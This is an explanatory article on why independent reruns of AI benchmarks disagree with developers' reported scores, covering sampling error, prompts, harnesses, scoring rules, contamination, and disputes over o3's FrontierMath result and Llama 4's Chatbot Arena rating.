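# Checking the benchmark scores that AI developers report: why outside tests disagree, why tests go out of date, and how audits could be made reliable

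## What a benchmark score is and what it takes to check one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers, customers and governments use to compare AI models. A company that announces a new model usually publishes a table of benchmark scores, most of which its own staff produced. Outsiders then run some of the same tests. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes cases in which models did worse in these independent tests than their developers had reported. It also describes tests that their makers meant to stay hard for years but that models saturated within months. A test is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another. The survey's charts draw on leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements, and Stanford HAI assumes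 that the company-reported figures are accurate. Buyers and regulators who read a launch announcement usually have to make the same assumption.

Several organisations outside the developers do the checking:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation that lives mainly on philanthropic grants and donations, runs public benchmarks itself and publishes the logs of most of its runs.
- Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranks models on an index of nine tests and describes its methods in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.
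- ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, maintains the ARC-AGI puzzle tests and verifies scores on them.
- METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task AI agents can complete and reviews companies' claims about risk.
- Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who use and oversee them.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.
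- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing, according to NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which it is a part.

### How a score is made

GPQA Diamond is a convenient example because it is one of the simplest tests to run. It has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Stanford HAI gives 81.2% for experts. The 65% figure is for the larger GPQA collection. The creators picked the Diamond questions from that collection partly because expert checkers had answered them correctly, so even the human score depends on who chose the questions and how.

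An evaluator first decides which tasks to run. This is trivial for GPQA Diamond, but it can go wrong on tests that need a working computer environment. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with the infrastructure.

Each question then needs a prompt, the text that surrounds it and gives instructions for answering. Epoch AI compared four widely used implementations of GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts. One ends with a request to think step by step, and another requires the last line of the reply to follow an exact format. Only some add a general instruction telling the model that it is a helpful assistant.

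The prompt is part of the harness, the software used to run the model through a test. On GPQA Diamond, the harness does little more than send questions and collect replies. On tests of AI agents, it also supplies tools, memory and retries, and can change the score more than any other choice in the set-up.

The evaluator also chooses the sampling settings. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model nearly always takes the most likely token. The default temperatures in the four implementations were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The evaluator also sets a budget, such as a limit on the length of the reply or a level of "reasoning effort". When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the average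 scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, chance could account for that spread, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much.

A score also depends on which version of the model was tested and where it ran. One product name can cover several versions, and a model with public weights may run on the servers of a dozen hosting companies. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut replies short. Others returned error messages, which counted as wrong answers in this experiment. One host failed to pass the effort setting to the model, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same result. These faults affected newer models most, although a model's first weeks are when people most want an independent score.

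A scorer marks the model's replies. For GPQA Diamond, the scorer is usually a short program that searches each reply for the chosen letter. Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format. Under this rule, an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs, well below the score expected from guessing, so its result reflects formatting more than knowledge of science. Tests with open-ended answers often use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of grader can also change the score.

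The last step is to average the results of repeated runs. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* page describes a run in which a model answers every question five times, and the published score is the share of correct answers among all 990 attempts. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test. Artificial Analysis repeats the tests in its current index between one and five times, depending on the test. The percentage in a launch table depends on all of these choices, but the table seldom lists them.

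Like other tests before it, GPQA Diamond is now out of date. Epoch AI called it "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), and Vals AI, another independent tester, no longer runs it on new models. It is still a useful example of how much we can learn from a score.

### How much of a score is chance

Suppose that a model answers 85% of the 198 questions correctly. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in a score, depends on the share of correct answers *p* and the number of questions *n*:

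√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.025

That is about 2.5 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the formula. The 198 questions are treated as a sample from a much larger pool of similar questions that the test could have used. A different sample would have been a little easier or harder for this model, and the standard error estimates how much the score typically varies from sample to sample. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so here it runs from about 80% to 90%.

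The uncertainty is larger when comparing two models, because both scores have sampling error. If the scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.54² + 2.54²), or about 3.6 points, and 1.96 times that is 7 points. Two models that score around 85% must therefore differ by about 14 of the 198 questions before chance is an unlikely explanation.

The margin of error narrows near the top of the scale. In CAISI's own runs, which NIST published, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6 is only just large enough to be meaningful, since the threshold for that pair is a little under 5 points. The one-point gap between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek is too small to be meaningful. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% with one effort setting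 and 96.1% with another, a difference of less than half a question.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. When several questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads it tends to get them all wrong, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with questions grouped this way, was three times what the formula gives.

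Running the test again and again seems the obvious cure, but it removes only part of the error. A score varies for two reasons: the model may answer the same question differently on another day, and the test happens to contain these questions and no others. With *K* runs per question, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

(variance between questions + variance within questions / *K*) / *n*

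More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Repetition can help even less on real tests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times, so there was little random variation to average out. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Twelve of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking remained too close to separate. The experiment used a fairly low temperature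 of 0.3. At a higher temperature, the answers would have varied more and repetition would have helped more.

Comparing two models' results question by question, known as pairing, can detect smaller differences. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores, so most of the effect of that shared difficulty cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how far apart two typical models must score on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, to be told apart. With one run each, they must differ by 11 points if the results are unpaired and 8 if they are paired. Pairing the results and averaging over many runs reduces this to only 2 to 4 points. Wang found across many tests that once results are paired, variation in the answers usually outweighs variation in the questions, so repeating the test helps more with a paired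 comparison than with a single score. Zhou and colleagues also paired their comparisons but still could not separate most neighbouring models, probably because the models answered so consistently and scored so close together. Pairing requires both models' results on every question, so a reader who has only two percentages from two companies must still use the 7-point margin.

Whether a score's uncertainty should include the luck of which questions were chosen depends on what the score is for. In February 2026 NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly these questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider set of questions like them. Repeated runs on the same questions can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but an estimate of generalized accuracy also has an error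 that only more questions can reduce. Two models may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### Four questions about one number

People often dispute a score for different reasons, and each reason calls for different evidence. They may doubt that the number can be reproduced, that it can be compared with a rival's, that the test measures what its name suggests, or that the company's wider claim is true.

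Reproducing a score means running the same questions on the same model with the same settings and getting a result that differs from the original by no more than chance would explain. Epoch AI compared the reported GPQA Diamond scores of eight leading models, one per developer, with its own runs and found no statistically significant differences. The widest gap was 2.8 points. This is reassuring, but the comparison was lenient because Epoch AI's standard errors, 2 to 3.2 points, included variation from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same 198. A developer could have overstated a score by three points and still passed. Epoch AI found a larger gap for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could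 not say which, since testers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used. A failed rerun may therefore be due to an undisclosed setting, a faulty host or an inflated score, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone.

A reproducible score may still be useless for comparing models. If one company lets its model answer each question many times and reports the majority answer, while another reports single attempts, both scores can be correct but the ranking based on them wrong. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes that includes the British and American ones, recommends scoring all models' outputs in the same way but is more flexible about how the models produce them. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator may need to adapt the prompt to that model, which testers call elicitation,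 and each adaptation makes the comparison with other models less even. No setting serves both to compare models and to measure the most one can do, so testers need to state which purpose they had in mind. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in early 2026.

Another issue is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies for the European Commission's research centre and listed construct validity among the recurring weaknesses of benchmarks. A high score on GPQA Diamond might reflect scientific reasoning, but it might also reflect skill at eliminating wrong options, or contamination, where the questions or answers were in the model's training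 data. NIST's analysis of 22 models also found that the difficulty the question writers assigned to each question was only weakly related to how difficult it was for the models. Either different things are difficult for models and people, or the difficulty labels were poor. Rerunning a benchmark can't settle whether it measures the right ability, because even a careful rerun uses the same questions.

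Most readers care about the wider claims that companies publish scores to support, such as that a model works at the level of an expert or is safe to release. Picking the right option in 96% of graduate-level questions does not show that a model can plan an experiment or notice that one has failed. In March 2026, researchers at Princeton University commented on NIST's draft guidance, using more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models to argue that accuracy is insufficient without reliability. They called their findings preliminary, but these were consistent with reports from the field that agents do less well in use than on tests. For a claim about safety, the relevant evidence also includes the company's internal test records, the safeguards around the model and sometimes versions that the public never sees. Outsiders can weigh that material only in an audit, which is a check of a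 developer's claim that uses non-public information as well as test results.

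## 2023 to late 2024: one model, several scores

One model can have several scores on the same benchmark, but in 2023 people commonly quoted a score as if it were a fixed property of the model. A public test has fixed questions and answers, so they could expect anyone who ran it on the same model to get the same number. The most quoted test was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 15,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* gives two examples of people quoting it. Google's chief executive announced in December 2023 that a version of its new Gemini model had "a score of 90.0%", the first to beat human experts. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg then boasted that the latest Llama model was "already around 82 MMLU". By that time, outsiders had already found different MMLU scores for the same model.

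### Identical weights, 15 points apart

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2023, users noticed that it listed a much lower MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA-65B than Meta's own paper did. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the code used to run the test. The company ran eight models through three programs for MMLU: the original from the University of California, Berkeley, which Meta had adapted; Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models); and the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used.

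All three programs put the same five worked examples before each question, but the rest of the prompt differed slightly. Only the Berkeley and HELM prompts opened with a line naming the subject, such as US foreign policy. HELM and EleutherAI put "Question:" before the question, and EleutherAI also put "Choices:" before the options.

The programs also differed in how they got an answer from the model's token probabilities. The Berkeley program took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability. HELM took the likeliest token in the model's whole vocabulary. If that token was a stray word such as "Zygote", the model got no credit in HELM, but it could still get the point in the Berkeley program by ranking the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's program compared the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it, by adding up the log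 probabilities of the tokens in each. A model could therefore give the right letter the highest probability and still lose the point because it gave the text of that option a low probability.

| Program | What it counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley original | likeliest of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% | 25.4% |
| HELM | likeliest token of all | 63.7% | 57.1% | 27.8% |
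| EleutherAI, early 2023 | likeliest of the four full answers | 48.8% | 52.7% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B's scores from HELM and EleutherAI were 14.9 points apart, although the weights were identical. LLaMA-65B scored higher than Falcon-40B, a rival open model, in two programs and lower in the third. Falcon-7B scored close to chance in the first two programs and 10 points above chance in the third, so no single correction could convert one program's scores into another's.

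EleutherAI's program differed in both the prompt and the way it read off the answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap. A software fault may also have contributed. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user blamed an error in how the program split text into tokens and expected a later version to raise LLaMA models' scores by about 5 points on average. Volunteers then rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

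### More gaps, and some errors in measuring them

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) collects 37 cases in which different ways of running, scoring or accounting for the same work gave conflicting results. Of these, 22 concern success rates and the rest concern costs or running times. The largest gap in success rates, up to 24.6 points, came from earlier experiments by Biderman and colleagues. Those experiments tested Mistral's models Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and changed only the wording of the prompt.

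Two more cases involve MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. Masters and colleagues compare the developers' own scores with those on a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard. They report gaps of about 18.5 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 22 points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

These two figures are probably too high, because the leaderboard doesn't display the plain percentage of correct answers. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* explains that it rescales each score so that blind guessing counts as zero. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 10%, the formula is

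(raw score − 10) / (100 − 10) × 100

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reproduces leaderboard data in which Llama's raw score is 53%, which becomes about 48% after rescaling. Meta's own figure, repeated on Accenture's *llama 3.1 70B Instruct* page, is 66.4%. The difference between 66.4 and 48 is almost exactly the gap reported in *Rollout Cards*, which therefore seems to compare Meta's raw score with a rescaled one. The gap between the two raw scores is about 13 points, and much of it may be because Meta asked the model to reason step by step. Qwen's raw leaderboard score of 56% becomes 51% after rescaling, so the same mistake would add 5 points to its gap, and the gap between raw scores would be nearer 17 points.

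The gap that Masters and colleagues list for Falcon-40B on MMLU also needs caution. They give 10.5 points, but the Hugging Face results they cite show a gap of only 3.1. The gaps that remain after these corrections are still larger than most differences between neighbouring models in the score tables that developers publish at launch.

Masters and colleagues also took outputs that other researchers had saved and changed only the rule for scoring them. Scores moved by 1 point on GPQA and 0.6 points on the programming test HumanEval, where scoring leaves little to interpret. They moved by 16.9 points on τ-bench, a test of using software tools, because one rule checked the final state of a database and others checked the steps that the model took. This change also reversed the ranking of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-Bench, which uses data-science competitions, the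 same submissions had a pass rate of 34.2% when passing meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. The experiment used public archives chosen because at least two scoring rules already existed for them, so it shows how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is.

### Unequal settings in launch tables

Differences between programs can arise by accident, but in a launch table the developer also chooses how to run its own model and which figures to quote for its rivals. In this period, the columns of a table often differed in their use of worked examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning, and voting over many answers.

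A "5-shot" prompt includes five worked examples that show the model what kind of answer the test expects. With step-by-step reasoning, or "chain of thought", the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) reports that OpenAI compared GPT-4o's MMLU score of 88.7% with step-by-step reasoning to other models' scores without it. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed in a caption that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step, but didn't make clear that the other models had not.

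Subtracting a fixed amount from the scores could not correct for this, because step-by-step reasoning did not help every model. Chan notes that Google's older PaLM model often did worse with it. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent test of the smaller Gemini Pro, also found somewhat lower scores on MMLU with it, probably because MMLU depends more on knowledge than on reasoning.

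Voting can raise a score without any change in the model. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If it answers five times independently and the majority counts, it gets the question right whenever at least three of the five answers are right. The probability of that is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

A vote of five raises the expected score on that question from 60% to 68%, and a vote of 33 would raise it to about 88%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five lowers the expected score to 32%. If the model always gives the same answer, voting changes nothing.

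*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, describes the refined form of voting that produced Gemini Ultra's 90.0%. The model wrote 32 step-by-step answers to each question. If enough of them agreed, the majority answer counted. Otherwise, the evaluators used the model's single most likely answer, reasoning that voting lowers accuracy when a model is inconsistent. They set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using another set of questions. Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with the single most likely answer, 85.0% with plain voting over 32 answers and 90.0% with the refined method. Plain voting was enough to raise GPT-4's score from 84.2% to 87.3%.

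Google's announcement compared Gemini Ultra's score from this method with GPT-4's score from an ordinary 5-shot prompt. Mai and Liang (2024) objected in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that this was not a controlled comparison. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both models were given 5-shot prompts, but Gemini Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3% when Google's method was used for both.

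A table could also mislead by quoting scores for an old version of a rival model. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it used the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan still considered Opus slightly better in use, and didn't think such tables were usually dishonest, since outsiders, including rival companies, struggled to keep track of OpenAI's unannounced updates.

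### What reruns could and could not show

In May 2024, to make MMLU scores comparable, Mai and Liang ran 25 models with nearly the same prompts and published every prompt and reply. Most results were close to the developers' figures, and the largest difference was 5 points. All eight models that were available only through their developers' services scored lower than reported, by 1.4 to 5 points, while 13 of the 17 with public weights scored slightly higher. MMLU has so many questions that the standard error of a score is only about a third of a point, so chance can't explain the larger differences.

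Inflated reporting would produce this pattern, but so would prompts that suited some models badly. Anthropic's service required its own prompt format for Claude 2 and rejected the standard one. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences when the scoring method required one letter, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction. Some developers had also tested internal versions that outsiders could not use, and many had not published their prompts in enough detail to copy. Outside tests also disagreed with each other about Gemini Pro. Google reported 71.8%, Mai and Liang measured 70.0%, and the independent test from December 2023 had produced a score of 65.2%.

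A more public dispute came around the end of 2024 over OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had reported that o1 solved 48.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test that the company later abandoned. According to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*, the researcher Alejandro Cuadron reran the test and got 30%. The two scores differ by 19 points, while chance would explain a difference of about 6 points on a test of 500 problems.

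The two runs used different harnesses. OpenAI had used Agentless, which leads a model through a fixed series of steps, while Cuadron used OpenHands, which lets the model decide how to proceed. Cuadron argued that OpenHands was the accepted standard at the time and suspected that Agentless, being more rigid, favoured models that had memorised solutions.

The harness could plausibly account for a gap of this size. Masters and colleagues describe two SWE-bench Verified submissions that used the same version of GPT-4o. The one with Agentless scored 15.6 points higher than the one with SWE-agent, which gives the model more freedom. Only 2.3 of those points depended on whether unanswered problems counted as failures. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, changing the harness made only a 4-point difference. So Cuadron's result is good evidence that o1 did poorly in OpenHands but weak evidence against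 OpenAI's figure. To check that figure, someone would have had to run o1 in Agentless with OpenAI's settings.

### Fresh copies of old questions

Testing every model with the same settings doesn't help if a model has already seen the questions. By 2024 the popular tests had been on the internet for years, and developers trained their models on much of the internet. One way to detect this contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that learned the skill should do about as well on the new questions, while one that memorised the old answers should do worse.

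Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They started from GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems, and had people write about 1,200 similar problems without help from a language model. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the original in the number of steps per solution, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve. They then tested leading open and closed models on both sets.

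The largest drop on the new problems was 8 points, revised down from 13 in the first version of the paper. Several families of models did worse at almost every size, but the strongest models hardly dropped, so it is unlikely that the new problems were simply harder. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests some memorisation, although the relationship was loose (*r*² = 0.36). With sets of this size, chance could produce a difference of about 3 points for a single model, so the method can detect heavy contamination but not a slight advantage.

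Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first, and in May 2024 it launched some of the first leaderboards with held-out questions, which neither developers nor the public could see in advance. This secrecy meant that outsiders couldn't check the questions for errors, and Scale AI was ranking companies that were also potential customers. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the tests on its own leaderboard with harder ones that were still public. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had saturated the old tests and that some models showed signs of contamination. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

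Testers have also dropped much of the method behind the early scores. Mai and Liang switched from comparing token probabilities to scoring the text that the model wrote, because many commercial services no longer revealed the probabilities. Leading models now reason step by step by default, so their scores depend more on the effort setting than on whether the prompt asks for reasoning. Independent testers such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run rival models themselves instead of copying figures from launch tables. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends going further, by keeping held-out questions under strict access controls and using tests that add new questions every month.

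Reporting has improved less. In April 2026, Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. They propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each result, containing the full record of what the model did and the rule used to score it. Others could then apply a different rule to the same record without running the model again.

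## December 2024 to the end of 2025: disputed launch results and how large the gaps really were

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 to the public four months later, and Epoch AI, which had built the test, measured the released model at about 10%. Prompts and harnesses had caused many of the gaps of 2023 and 2024. In the two best-known disputes of 2025, a further cause was that the company released a different model from the one that had earned the headline score.

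### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program marks the answer. Crouse's *OpenAI’s o3* (2025) dates Epoch AI's result to 18 April 2025.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, used more computing power per question, or tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 that Epoch AI used. With sets of this size, chance would explain a difference of about 7 points, but the gap was 15.

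The choice of problems can explain only part of the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. If the later set includes all 180 earlier problems, o3 could have scored at most 16% on those 180, and only if it failed all 110 newer problems.

The amount of computing probably mattered more. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the launch that o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it could use an unusually large amount of computing on each question. Epoch AI set a tighter limit. It raised that limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, in November 2025, when newer models kept reaching the old one, so the April run was probably limited to about 100,000.

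A similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, supports this explanation. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could run Python code. Epoch AI measured 11%, although its harness also let the model run Python. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who had transcripts of the high-scoring run, described them as extremely long, with the model often catching its own errors and going back. The mathematician believed that the public had no way to get that performance from o3-mini. The transcripts don't show how much of the gap came from the harness and how much from the computing, since a good harness helps a model use a large amount of computing.

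OpenAI also changed the o3 model itself between the December preview and the release. ARC Prize tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1, its first set of puzzles. The preview scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025). At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, too few for a ranking. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, adapted for chat and other products, and that customers would not get the preview's level of computing.

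The drop on ARC-AGI-1 may overstate the difference between the two models. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model on it directly. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect less training on this kind of puzzle, which would not affect a mathematics test.

More computing power and a different model are the most likely main causes of the FrontierMath gap. Outsiders could not work out how much of the 15-point gap each one caused, because OpenAI never sold the preview and did not describe its set-up in enough detail for anyone to copy it.

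OpenAI's o3 announcement had given two FrontierMath scores, one above 25% and one of 10% or less, and its o3-mini announcement had given a similar pair. Epoch AI's rerun was in line with the lower o3 score, which weakens the charge that OpenAI invented its result. But the company promoted the higher score without explaining what it took to produce it, and the o3 model that customers could buy in April did not perform that well.

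### Who paid for FrontierMath and who could see it

FrontierMath had already caused another controversy before the rerun. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, on which it had just announced a record score. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a planned held-out set of 50, whose solutions Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI was still finalising that set in January, so it could not have served as a check on the December score.

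Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. The contract would have let Epoch AI tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

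Access to the problems could raise a score if a developer trained a model on them or used them to choose between versions of a model during development. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI against training on the problems, and an OpenAI employee wrote that the company had not used them to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Outsiders could not check either statement.

The held-out problems allow a partial check of later models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI can see all 290 problems in the main private set and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4, a separate set of 48 harder problems, it solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI could not see and 25% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the main set would have needed a gap of about 15 points.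 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once in two runs, and five of the eight were held out.

These results show no sign that access helped OpenAI's later models, although they could miss a moderate advantage. They also can't show whether access helped o3 score 25%, because OpenAI ran that test without Epoch AI. The scores are less exact than they look, because 42% of the problems contained errors that Epoch AI fixed in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

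A developer can pay for testing without getting this kind of access. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found.

### The Llama 4 that topped up Meta's launch

The other well-known dispute of 2025 concerned a leaderboard with no fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by the organisation LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of its votes equal to

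1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%.

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a rating of 1417 for the larger one, Maverick, and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". The version that people could download was different. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes a post by Ethan Mollick, who compared answers from the two versions and wrote that they weren't close.

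In response, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes with the prompts and answers, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found the downloadable version in 32nd place.

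Meta had not clearly broken a rule. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that the Arena did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". The launch post also showed this label, but Meta did not tell readers that the rating was for a different model from the one they could download.

Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied it. In January 2026 The Decoder reported an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun's account fits what happened on the Arena. It does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can use different models for different benchmarks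 without training any of them on test questions.

### Picking the best of many private entries

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested many more versions on the Arena than the public saw. They collected a sample of votes from January to March, in the run-up to Llama 4, and identified 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena. They disclosed this and said they became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to get few votes.

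Private testing can inflate a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Each rating has random error because it is based on a limited number of votes. If a company tests several versions and publishes only the highest rating, that rating will tend to be too high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher of two ratings is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. This rises to about 1.5 standard errors for the highest of 10 ratings, 2.0 for the highest of 27 and 2.2 for the highest of 50.

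Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With an error that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. A company that tests different versions can gain from real differences between them as well as from luck.

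The size of the possible gain is harder to establish. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Voting error alone could not produce either figure. A 50-point gain from 20 versions would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the simulated gain must come from the differences in quality that the team assumed.

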